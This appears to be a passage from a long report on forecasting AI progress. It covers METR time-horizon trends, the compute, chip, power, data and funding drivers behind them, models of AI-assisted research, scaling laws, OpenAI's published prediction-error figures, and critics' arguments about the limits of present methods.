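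Nguyen and Fithian tested their method on tasks they had not used to fit it, and it predicted success better than a version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of those models' estimates moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

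They do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the estimates were nearly identical to METR's published horizons. The steady trend therefore seems to reflect ability itself, but the conversion into hours is less certain.

The flat stretch may explain part of the jump from GPT-4's four minutes to o1's 40, but it can't explain the growth from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. That growth took place beyond 30 minutes, where difficulty again rose with each doubling.

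Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between task length and difficulty would stay the same for tasks longer than those in METR's suite. If difficulty rises steeply with length there, time horizons could appear to stall while ability keeps improving at its old pace. If difficulty levels off again, time horizons could rise sharply even though ability is not improving any faster. Researchers would have to measure how difficult the longer tasks are for many different models to tell these cases apart.

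### S-curves in succession

The idea behind the two-part model does not depend on its failed forecast. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points levels off only after the last inflection point. Before the first, every factor grows exponentially, and their growth rates add up. As each factor levels off, its contribution to the growth rate disappears, but the others keep the product rising.

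With four factors, the growth rate falls from about four units to three, then two, then one, then zero. The theorem therefore describes growth whose doubling time lengthens with each step, whereas METR's doubling time shortened around 2024. The two-part model can produce this speed-up because its reasoning factor adds almost nothing until reasoning models appear. In April, Epoch AI tested several curves on data it had held back and found that three of four capability measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models.

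Suppose that each new method doubles the time horizon every four months for a year, an eightfold increase, and then yields no further gains. If a new method arrives every January, the horizon grows 512-fold in three years, and METR's chart shows a nearly straight line. If none arrives in the fourth January, growth stops, but the first three years of data look the same as they would have if one had arrived.

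People who saw a plateau in pretraining in late 2024 mistook the end of one S-curve for the end of the whole series. Toronto's SARS outbreak was similar, with a second wave beginning after the first had levelled off. But a series can also end. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of engine technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody has wanted to pay for a successor.

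For people who know nothing about the causes of a trend, the blog recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019, the median forecast is another seven years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. On this view, anyone who expects an earlier end should explain either what will cause it or why the rule does not apply.

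The answer depends on when the trend began. The blog's rule uses the time since a trend last changed shape, and METR's trend changed around the start of 2024. Less than three years have passed since then, so the rule gives about a 40% chance of another change within two years. That change could be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

Lindy's Law is meant for cases where nothing is known about the process, but researchers know something about what drives AI progress. Ge and colleagues likewise conclude that only knowledge of the field can show whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

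## What drives the trend, and how long can the drivers keep growing?

Frontier models improve because developers use several times more compute each year and because better methods get more out of it. That growth in compute depends on training budgets that more than triple every year, which can't go on for long. Compute growth will probably slow by about 2030 unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster. This slowdown would make AI capability take longer to double, but it wouldn't end progress. AI systems that do AI research could make up for the slowdown, but the published evidence suggests they don't yet speed up research enough.

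### Training compute

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch has little data on closed models trained after early 2025, so the figure describes the early 2020s better than the past year.

Higher spending accounts for most of this growth. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured fivefold.

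Part of the money has paid for longer training runs. Each year, runs have become about 1.4 times as long, and Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that they could last a full year by around 2029 (90% interval 2026 to 2036). Epoch considers longer runs unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

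Compute for reinforcement learning has grown much faster than total training compute, but it can't do so for long because it is part of that total. OpenAI said it used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, which was released four months earlier. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of training compute and kept growing at that rate, while the total grew fourfold a year, it would take up the whole total in ten months and could then grow only as fast as the total. Hobbs and colleagues expected developers to reach this point in 2026. They describe the growth as tenfold a year, and at that rate reinforcement learning would take five years to grow from 1% to the whole total. The date therefore depends heavily on shares and growth rates that companies don't publish.

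The speed-up since 2024 began with reasoning models, so some of it may be a one-time gain from moving compute into reinforcement learning. If so, the doubling time should lengthen once the move is complete. METR's figures up to November 2026 show no sign of this yet.

### Chips and memory

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a temporary dip before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

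The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If two companies with a combined 20% share kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip factories and data centres allowed. They would reach that limit sooner if Google, Meta and xAI also grew quickly.

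Chips that serve customers are also unavailable for training. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry could not buy enough compute to meet demand, even with nearly $700 billion of capital spending expected for the year. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to supply tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

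How fast a chip can run a model depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic speed. To produce each token, chips fetch the model's weights from memory and exchange results with one another, so a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index that accounts for both memory and arithmetic speed. By this measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for running models may therefore have more room to grow than chip sales alone suggest.

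### Electricity

The power needed for a frontier training run has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2011, more slowly than compute because chips have become more efficient. Epoch's 2024 study, on which Hobbs and colleagues rely, found that runs with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 would be possible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first physical limit. Such a run might need six gigawatts. At the time, all data centres in the United States used about 20 gigawatts, and the whole country averaged 477.

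No local grid is likely to supply six gigawatts to one site, so developers would have to split a training run that needs this much power across several sites. Google has already trained a model across multiple data centres. Cooling water is an easier problem, since new designs can recirculate it in a closed loop, though companies may avoid these designs if they cost more.

This limit can be partly foreseen, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Developers must therefore have already started, or soon start, most of the large sites they will use in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7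 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a larger site before then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months. That would slow training less than it seems, because companies can train models across linked sites.

Local opposition to data centres could bring the limit forward. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in *The Economist* of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

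### Human-written data

Developers have increased the data used to train frontier models by about 2.6 times a year since 2010. People add text to the web much more slowly, so developers will eventually run short of new human writing. Hobbs and colleagues expect data to become a barrier at about the same time as power, or slightly later.

Developers can add images, sound and video to their training data, and have models generate practice material. Generated data works best where a machine can check it. A program can produce a million algebra problems and discard every wrong solution, but it can't reliably identify poor legal strategies. A shortage of human data would therefore hold back skills much more when a machine can't check the results.

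Better data may also explain part of what looks like better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, a researcher who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Careful filtering of web text is probably a one-time improvement, but companies can keep building new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI systems may help them do so.

### Money

Keeping up the recent growth in compute would soon require implausible sums. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has risen about 70% a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year. Together, these increases let the companies buy about 2.5 times as much new computing power each year as the year before, which matches the growth in chip sales.

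Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold every year. Epoch takes $1 trillion in 2027, a little under 1% of world output, as a plausible starting point. Spending would then have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is about a sixth of current annual world output. Epoch concludes that this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop, because even constant spending adds new and better chips each year.

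Investors could also lose patience before then. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. In August, however, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's example to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. By the third quarter the company was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

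By November there were signs that growth in AI spending was slowing. Freedom Bunker (2026), a commentary website, collected figures from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses and can see what they spend on AI. Spending on tokens by Ramp's customers rose 42% in July but only 1.5% in August and September combined. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices, and this time customers did not buy enough extra tokens to make up for the cuts. Ramp's chief executive thought that many tasks, such as accounting, no longer benefited from a more capable model. Nvidia's shares fell about 35% from their October record before the company reported its results.

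These figures are weak evidence of a lasting fall in demand. They cover one card company's customers, of whom the top 1% account for 80% of the spending, and in the week ending 15 November spending was again 12% higher than a month earlier. Ramp's economist attributed the fall to the price cuts rather than weak demand. The size of developers' spending commitments should worry investors more. Anthropic reported $895 billion of committed spending in its stock-market filing, more than 22 years' worth at its third-quarter rate. If revenue grew more slowly than developers assumed when they signed these contracts, they would have to cut something, and future training runs would be an obvious candidate.

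### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency triples, a training run that once needed 30,000 chips needs 10,000. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of a threefold yearly gain for pretraining, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold yearly gains for the whole process of building a model.

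The estimates differ so much because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers estimate how much of a model's improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods. If they underestimate the compute, they overestimate algorithmic progress. Their information about compute has been poor since 2024. Hobbs and colleagues report that better algorithms produced between 5% and 40% of the gains in text prediction from 2012 to 2023, and that larger models, more data and more compute produced the rest.

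Efficiency has no known limit comparable to the supply of electricity. The easy discoveries may already have been made, or someone may find another idea as useful as the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that underlies today's language models. The transformer accounted for more than a tenth of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023.

But algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Researchers need chips to try out their ideas, and in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Some discoveries help only large models. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, pretraining methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. A company whose compute stopped growing might therefore find fewer improvements, and those it found might be worth less.

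### What slower compute growth would do

Capability has roughly followed the logarithm of compute, so that each multiplication of compute by five brings about the same gain. (Whether present methods will keep producing such gains is the subject of the next section.) If compute grows twofold a year instead of fivefold, the pace falls to

log 2 / log 5 = 0.43

or 43% of what it was. A time horizon that doubled every four months would then double about every nine. This assumes that all progress comes from compute. If half of it comes from algorithms that a slowdown leaves unaffected, the pace is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43, or about 72%, and the doubling time is about 5.6 months.

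| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time if all progress comes from compute | Doubling time if half comes from unaffected algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2.5 times | 7 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times | 9.3 months | 5.6 months |
| 1.5 times | 16 months | 6.4 months |
| None | Progress stops | 8 months |

The row for 2.5 times matches the current growth in chip sales. The row for 1.5 times roughly matches what would happen if training budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved. After three years at twofold growth, a one-hour horizon would reach about 15 hours in the middle column and 87 hours in the last, compared with 512 hours at the present pace.

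Epoch's ECI data suggest that compute contributes a little more than half of the trend. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute adds about 10.5 points a year. A threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, equivalent to tripling compute, adds another seven. The total of 17.5 is somewhat above the 14 to 16 points observed. With this split, if compute growth fell to twofold a year and algorithms kept improving at their old rate, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to six months.

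Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms would slow down too. They use a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is the compute available for experiments. λ measures how strongly additional compute speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiments and training runs receive constant shares of a company's compute, every source of progress then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This case corresponds to the middle column of the table.

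One prediction of the model is that, on logarithmic scales, the time horizon rises with training compute along a straight line with the same slope in each family of AI models. They tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for how well each AI model balanced size and data. This support is limited because there were only two families, the lines bent slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were converted from other benchmarks.

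Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend would imply. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

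The forecast's dates are outdated because it starts from the seven-month doubling time. If the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 kept doubling every four months, it would reach 160 hours, or about a working month, by mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A slowdown in 2028 would still delay later milestones, such as tasks that take a year.

### AI that does AI research

The model of Whitfill and colleagues omits the possibility that AI systems could speed up progress by helping to build their successors, even if compute does not grow faster. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, and each better system might improve the next one faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. This need not lead to acceleration, because each improvement may also make the next one harder to find.

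In the extreme case, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and total research effort, R, replaces E in the equation above. If software becomes twice as efficient at running models as well as training them, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore doubles whenever A does, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β, which means that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency.

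Small differences in λ and β decide whether progress speeds up or fades. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, a doubling of effort yields two doublings of efficiency, and each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. If β is instead 1, a doubling of effort yields only half a doubling of efficiency, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and progress fades. Economists have found that steady progress requires ever more research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a doubling of effort yields one doubling of efficiency, which is the boundary between speeding up and fading, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year.

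AI does not do all the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 is the slope from before, the number of ECI points gained per unit of log algorithmic efficiency. If the return to research is one, a model that scores one ECI point higher must raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Early 2025 tools had no clear benefit, but after models had gained 16 points, staff at Anthropic reported being four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. To meet the condition over those 16 points, they would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive.

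Two adjustments change this estimate in opposite directions. Faster engineers speed up only the part of research that depends on people, and salaries make up roughly a third of the cost of developing a model. Counting a third of the gain gives about 3% per point, a fifth of the threshold, which matches the low end of Naam's estimate of the shortfall. But if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about twice as high and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the unadjusted 9% would be enough. Only the companies have the data to settle this, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and AI agents.

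Averages can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. There are signs that the feedback is strengthening in this way. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic may be another sign.

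Most of these figures measure activity or narrow judgements, and they come from companies reporting on themselves. In October, AI agents at OpenAI still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours. In November, Epoch tried six models, including the top two on its index, on work from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Scarce compute could block the loop even if AI became an excellent researcher, because a million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. More researchers would help a great deal if clever experimental design could replace large experiments, but otherwise adding them would soon help very little. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to estimate from company data how well researchers can substitute for compute was inconclusive.

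Compute can also limit progress after a discovery. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a new algorithm improves a model only if the training run is large enough to exploit it. Better algorithms then accumulate unused until the company has more chips. Progress is also limited when AI speeds up only part of the work. If two steps of training each use half the compute and AI improves one until it needs almost no compute, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and AI has to improve the other step before progress can continue. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until it reaches the next bottleneck.

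Acceleration could also remain confined to tasks that machines can check. Software that trains AI models more efficiently is relatively easy to test, so a feedback loop might produce rapid gains in programming and mathematics but much slower gains in work that depends on judgement. Revenue from these gains would still pay for more chips, creating a second feedback loop. This loop is slower because factories, power stations and data centres take time to build, but it is the only one that relieves the shortage of compute.

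## Do present methods lead to the next leaps?

The present methods for building frontier models (pretraining, reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning) were still producing large gains in late 2026. Researchers disagree about how much the next gains will cost and whether further use of these methods can produce some human abilities, such as learning a job by doing it.

People who say that AI is "hitting a wall" may be making any of three claims. The first is that present methods stop working, so models no longer improve when developers add compute and data. The second is that the methods work but become too expensive to push further. The third is that the methods keep working at an affordable price but still fail at some tasks, so a system could prove theorems and be unable to tidy a kitchen. Evidence against one claim often has no bearing on the others. For example, a new record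 in mathematics shows that the methods haven't stopped working, but it isn't evidence about household robots.

### What lower error costs

A scaling law is an observed regularity that links a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. The best-known one comes from a team at Google's DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained hundreds of models and fitted this formula to their errors:

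L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible error, which remains because even a perfect model could not know how a sentence will continue after "She opened the door and saw". The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the size of the model cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by 18%.

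A developer gains most by increasing model size and data together. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla performed better. The formula gives errors of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

The table shows how much compute it takes to lower the error in steps of 0.05, starting from Chinchilla. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, and in this calculation both increase by the same factor. The last column gives the time each step takes if compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020.

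| Predicted error | Total compute | Increase for this step | Time for this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.94 | 1 | – | – |
| 1.89 | 4.5 | 4.5 times | 11 months |
| 1.84 | 32 | 7 times | 15 months |
| 1.79 | 530 | 16 times | 21 months |
| 1.74 | 71,000 | 130 times | 37 months |

Each step lowers the error by the same amount, but the first takes less than a fivefold increase in compute and the last takes a 130-fold increase. As long as compute grows exponentially, these returns diminish slowly enough that progress looks fairly regular. If compute only doubled each year, as limits on money and power might require, the last step alone would take seven years.

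Real models have needed large increases in pretraining compute. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to pretrain and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, a 67-fold increase. The usual rule of thumb is a hundredfold increase for each GPT generation, which takes nearly three years if compute grows fivefold a year.

The constants in the formula describe the methods of 2022. Better algorithms and cleaner data reduce the error at a given size, so developers have needed less compute than the table implies. The irreducible error, E, is also not known precisely. Epoch AI re-analysed DeepMind's results in 2024 and put it at about 1.82. If that is right, no amount of compute would achieve the errors in the last two rows of the table.

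### Lower error and new abilities

A developer who knows how far a model's error will fall still doesn't know what the model will be able to do. The error is an average over all tokens, and few tokens depend on any one skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a hard calculation. A model that raises its probability for the right result from 1% to 90% has learned to do these calculations, but its average error falls by only 0.00045. Another model could lower its error much further by getting better at predicting how people lay out documents.

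Abilities can also appear suddenly while a model's error falls smoothly. If a task takes 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. A benchmark that marks only the final answer will show almost no progress for years and then a sudden leap.

The choice of training text also matters. In *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, Chung and Kim (2026) trained models on four datasets and tested them on ten benchmarks. The models did better on benchmarks whose words were more common in their training text. Two models could therefore have similar average errors but quite different skills. The largest model had only three billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in frontier models.

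### OpenAI's error figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless wants AI companies to adopt prediction error as a common measure of progress. He disclosed OpenAI's internal figures, which AI companies normally keep secret, in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. These figures measure log-perplexity, another name for the error L in the scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A lower figure means better predictions.

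| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The probabilities are geometric means calculated from the log-perplexities. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures the error on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The figures therefore can't be compared with those for Chinchilla or for other companies' models tested on different data.

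Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He concedes that he doesn't know what they will be, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. His forecast extends a pattern he found after the fact in a handful of models from one company.

The figures are good evidence that pretraining still works, although it barely advanced at OpenAI for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reads the chart as showing that the error changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and is lower still for an unreleased model. People who said in 2024 that pretraining had plateaued were therefore describing a real plateau, but it has since ended. Pachocki attributes the fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to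 a lesser extent to AI systems doing the work.

The flat stretch in error weakens Pachocki's case for using it as the central measure. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, METR's time horizon rose from four minutes to about six hours while the error hardly moved. Pachocki himself points out that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. He thinks later training draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If so, a model can have a large reserve of unused ability, and its error is a poor guide to what it can do today.

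The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is also partly an artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens. OpenAI's newer models use a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. Without a correction, the newer models would look worse than they are, and the chart would understate progress before 2026.

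Nobody knows the irreducible error of OpenAI's code either. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 15% of the avoidable error if that floor is 0.3, but 44% if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening curve could later be taken as a sign of either a stall or near-perfection. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found better methods or simply paid for a much larger run.

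### Are the gains becoming too expensive?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In its November 2026 report, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel credits the main advances since 2021 to ever more compute and data. It finds that shortages of both are now shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 12 panellists, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, expect smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more in the next phase.

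The panel does not predict a stall, although Constantin's headline could be read that way. It says that if the current pace holds, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual collection of data from the institute that also hosts AI100, says that capability is accelerating. The two are compatible because the panel was judging a method and the index measures results. One of the index's examples, a rise from 60% to nearly 100% in a year on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, is weak because OpenAI found in February 2026 that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

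Twelve days after the AI100 report appeared, OpenAI published its error figures. They show that at least one company was still making large gains in pretraining. OpenAI didn't disclose what those gains cost, so the panel could still be right about the expense.

Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports Ord's argument that developers must multiply the compute for reinforcement learning by about 10,000 to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. By that estimate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

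A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning is cheap only while reinforcement learning is a small part of the training budget. If it starts at 0.01% of the budget, the increase adds 1% to the total, but if it starts at half, the total grows about 50-fold.

Inference compute has a different drawback. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference with every answer. If an answer that used to cost one cent needs 100 times as much reasoning, a million answers cost $1 million instead of $10,000.

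Ord also tried to work out how much of the improvement in reasoning models came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer reasoning. He plotted scores against the number of tokens a model used and measured how far the original model fell below the trend for its retrained version. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the gap was only six percentage points. He attributed the remaining gain to longer reasoning. The division isn't clean, because reinforcement learning taught the model to use long reasoning productively.

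Epoch AI agrees with much of this but thinks Ord overstates the burden. There is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, and developers have probably made it much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3. The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls quickly. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 88% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle test at an estimated cost of about $4,500 per puzzle. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for 52 cents per puzzle.

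Both can be right, because falling prices help most with things that AI can already do. A company trying to do something new still pays the high initial price, and it has to earn that back before rivals offer the same ability for much less. So whether companies can afford the next gains depends on revenue as well as scaling laws.

### What may be missing

Other critics accept that scores will keep rising but doubt that present methods can produce a system that learns and acts as flexibly as a person.

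One supposed gap in present methods is that models don't learn from experience. Developers normally fix a model's weights when training ends, so after six months in an office it has only the notes it kept, while a new employee would have learned which instructions to question and whom to ask. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this a central complaint in *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predates the models of 2026. He also thinks reinforcement learning is a crude way to train models. A model may work through hundreds of steps and receive a single score at the end. If the attempt succeeds, training reinforces every step, including the mistaken ones.

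People also need far fewer examples. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every trick. A student who did nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. A teenager can learn to drive in roughly ten hours, which no AI system has matched. Sutskever thinks 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that the field must now return to research. He expected present methods to keep improving for a while, so he was arguing that they have gaps more than that they will stall.

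Reliability is a third concern. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token after another. If each step has a 1% chance of going irrecoverably wrong, only 37% of answers survive 100 steps. But reasoning models can recover from many of their mistakes, because they notice them and go back. If errors simply accumulated, models could not have time horizons of many hours. A milder version of the concern has better support. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*, drawing on the AI Index, reports that AI agents still failed about one task in three, and that models which won gold medals in mathematics could read a traditional clock only about half the time. OpenAI's research agents were similarly unreliable on short tasks.

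The gap is widest in the physical world. By the same figures, robots succeeded at about 89% of tasks in simulation but only 12% of real household tasks. LeCun expects such failures from systems that learn mainly from text, since a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model is trained on. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He would instead train systems to predict in abstract terms how a situation will develop, ignoring unpredictable details, and to plan with those predictions.

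Gary Marcus argues for a different remedy, which is to give neural networks explicit rules and facts of the kind ordinary software uses. He thinks the networks need these because they do well near their training data but fail unpredictably away from it. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra amounted to general intelligence, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. Models improve when they can write and run programs, which Marcus takes as support for his view and his opponents take as proof that a minor addition was enough.

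Better pretraining doesn't automatically close such gaps. GPT-6.2 Astra has far lower prediction error than GPT-5.2. In *AI #197*, thezvi found it more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical respects, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. This is one user's impression, but it is what one would expect if lower prediction error doesn't always make a model more useful.

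### The record of fallen barriers

People who expect present methods to go much further argue that past predictions of failure proved wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said for years that critics keep naming barriers that developers then overcome by scaling up and making modest changes. Pachocki's history of OpenAI's models supports him, because the models gained new abilities without anyone designing a separate mechanism for any of them. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions, and GPT-4 could reason in steps well enough for OpenAI to build reasoning models from it.

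A modest change in method can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, compares models with and without reasoning on three science and mathematics benchmarks. It estimates that a model without reasoning would have needed about ten times more training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale.

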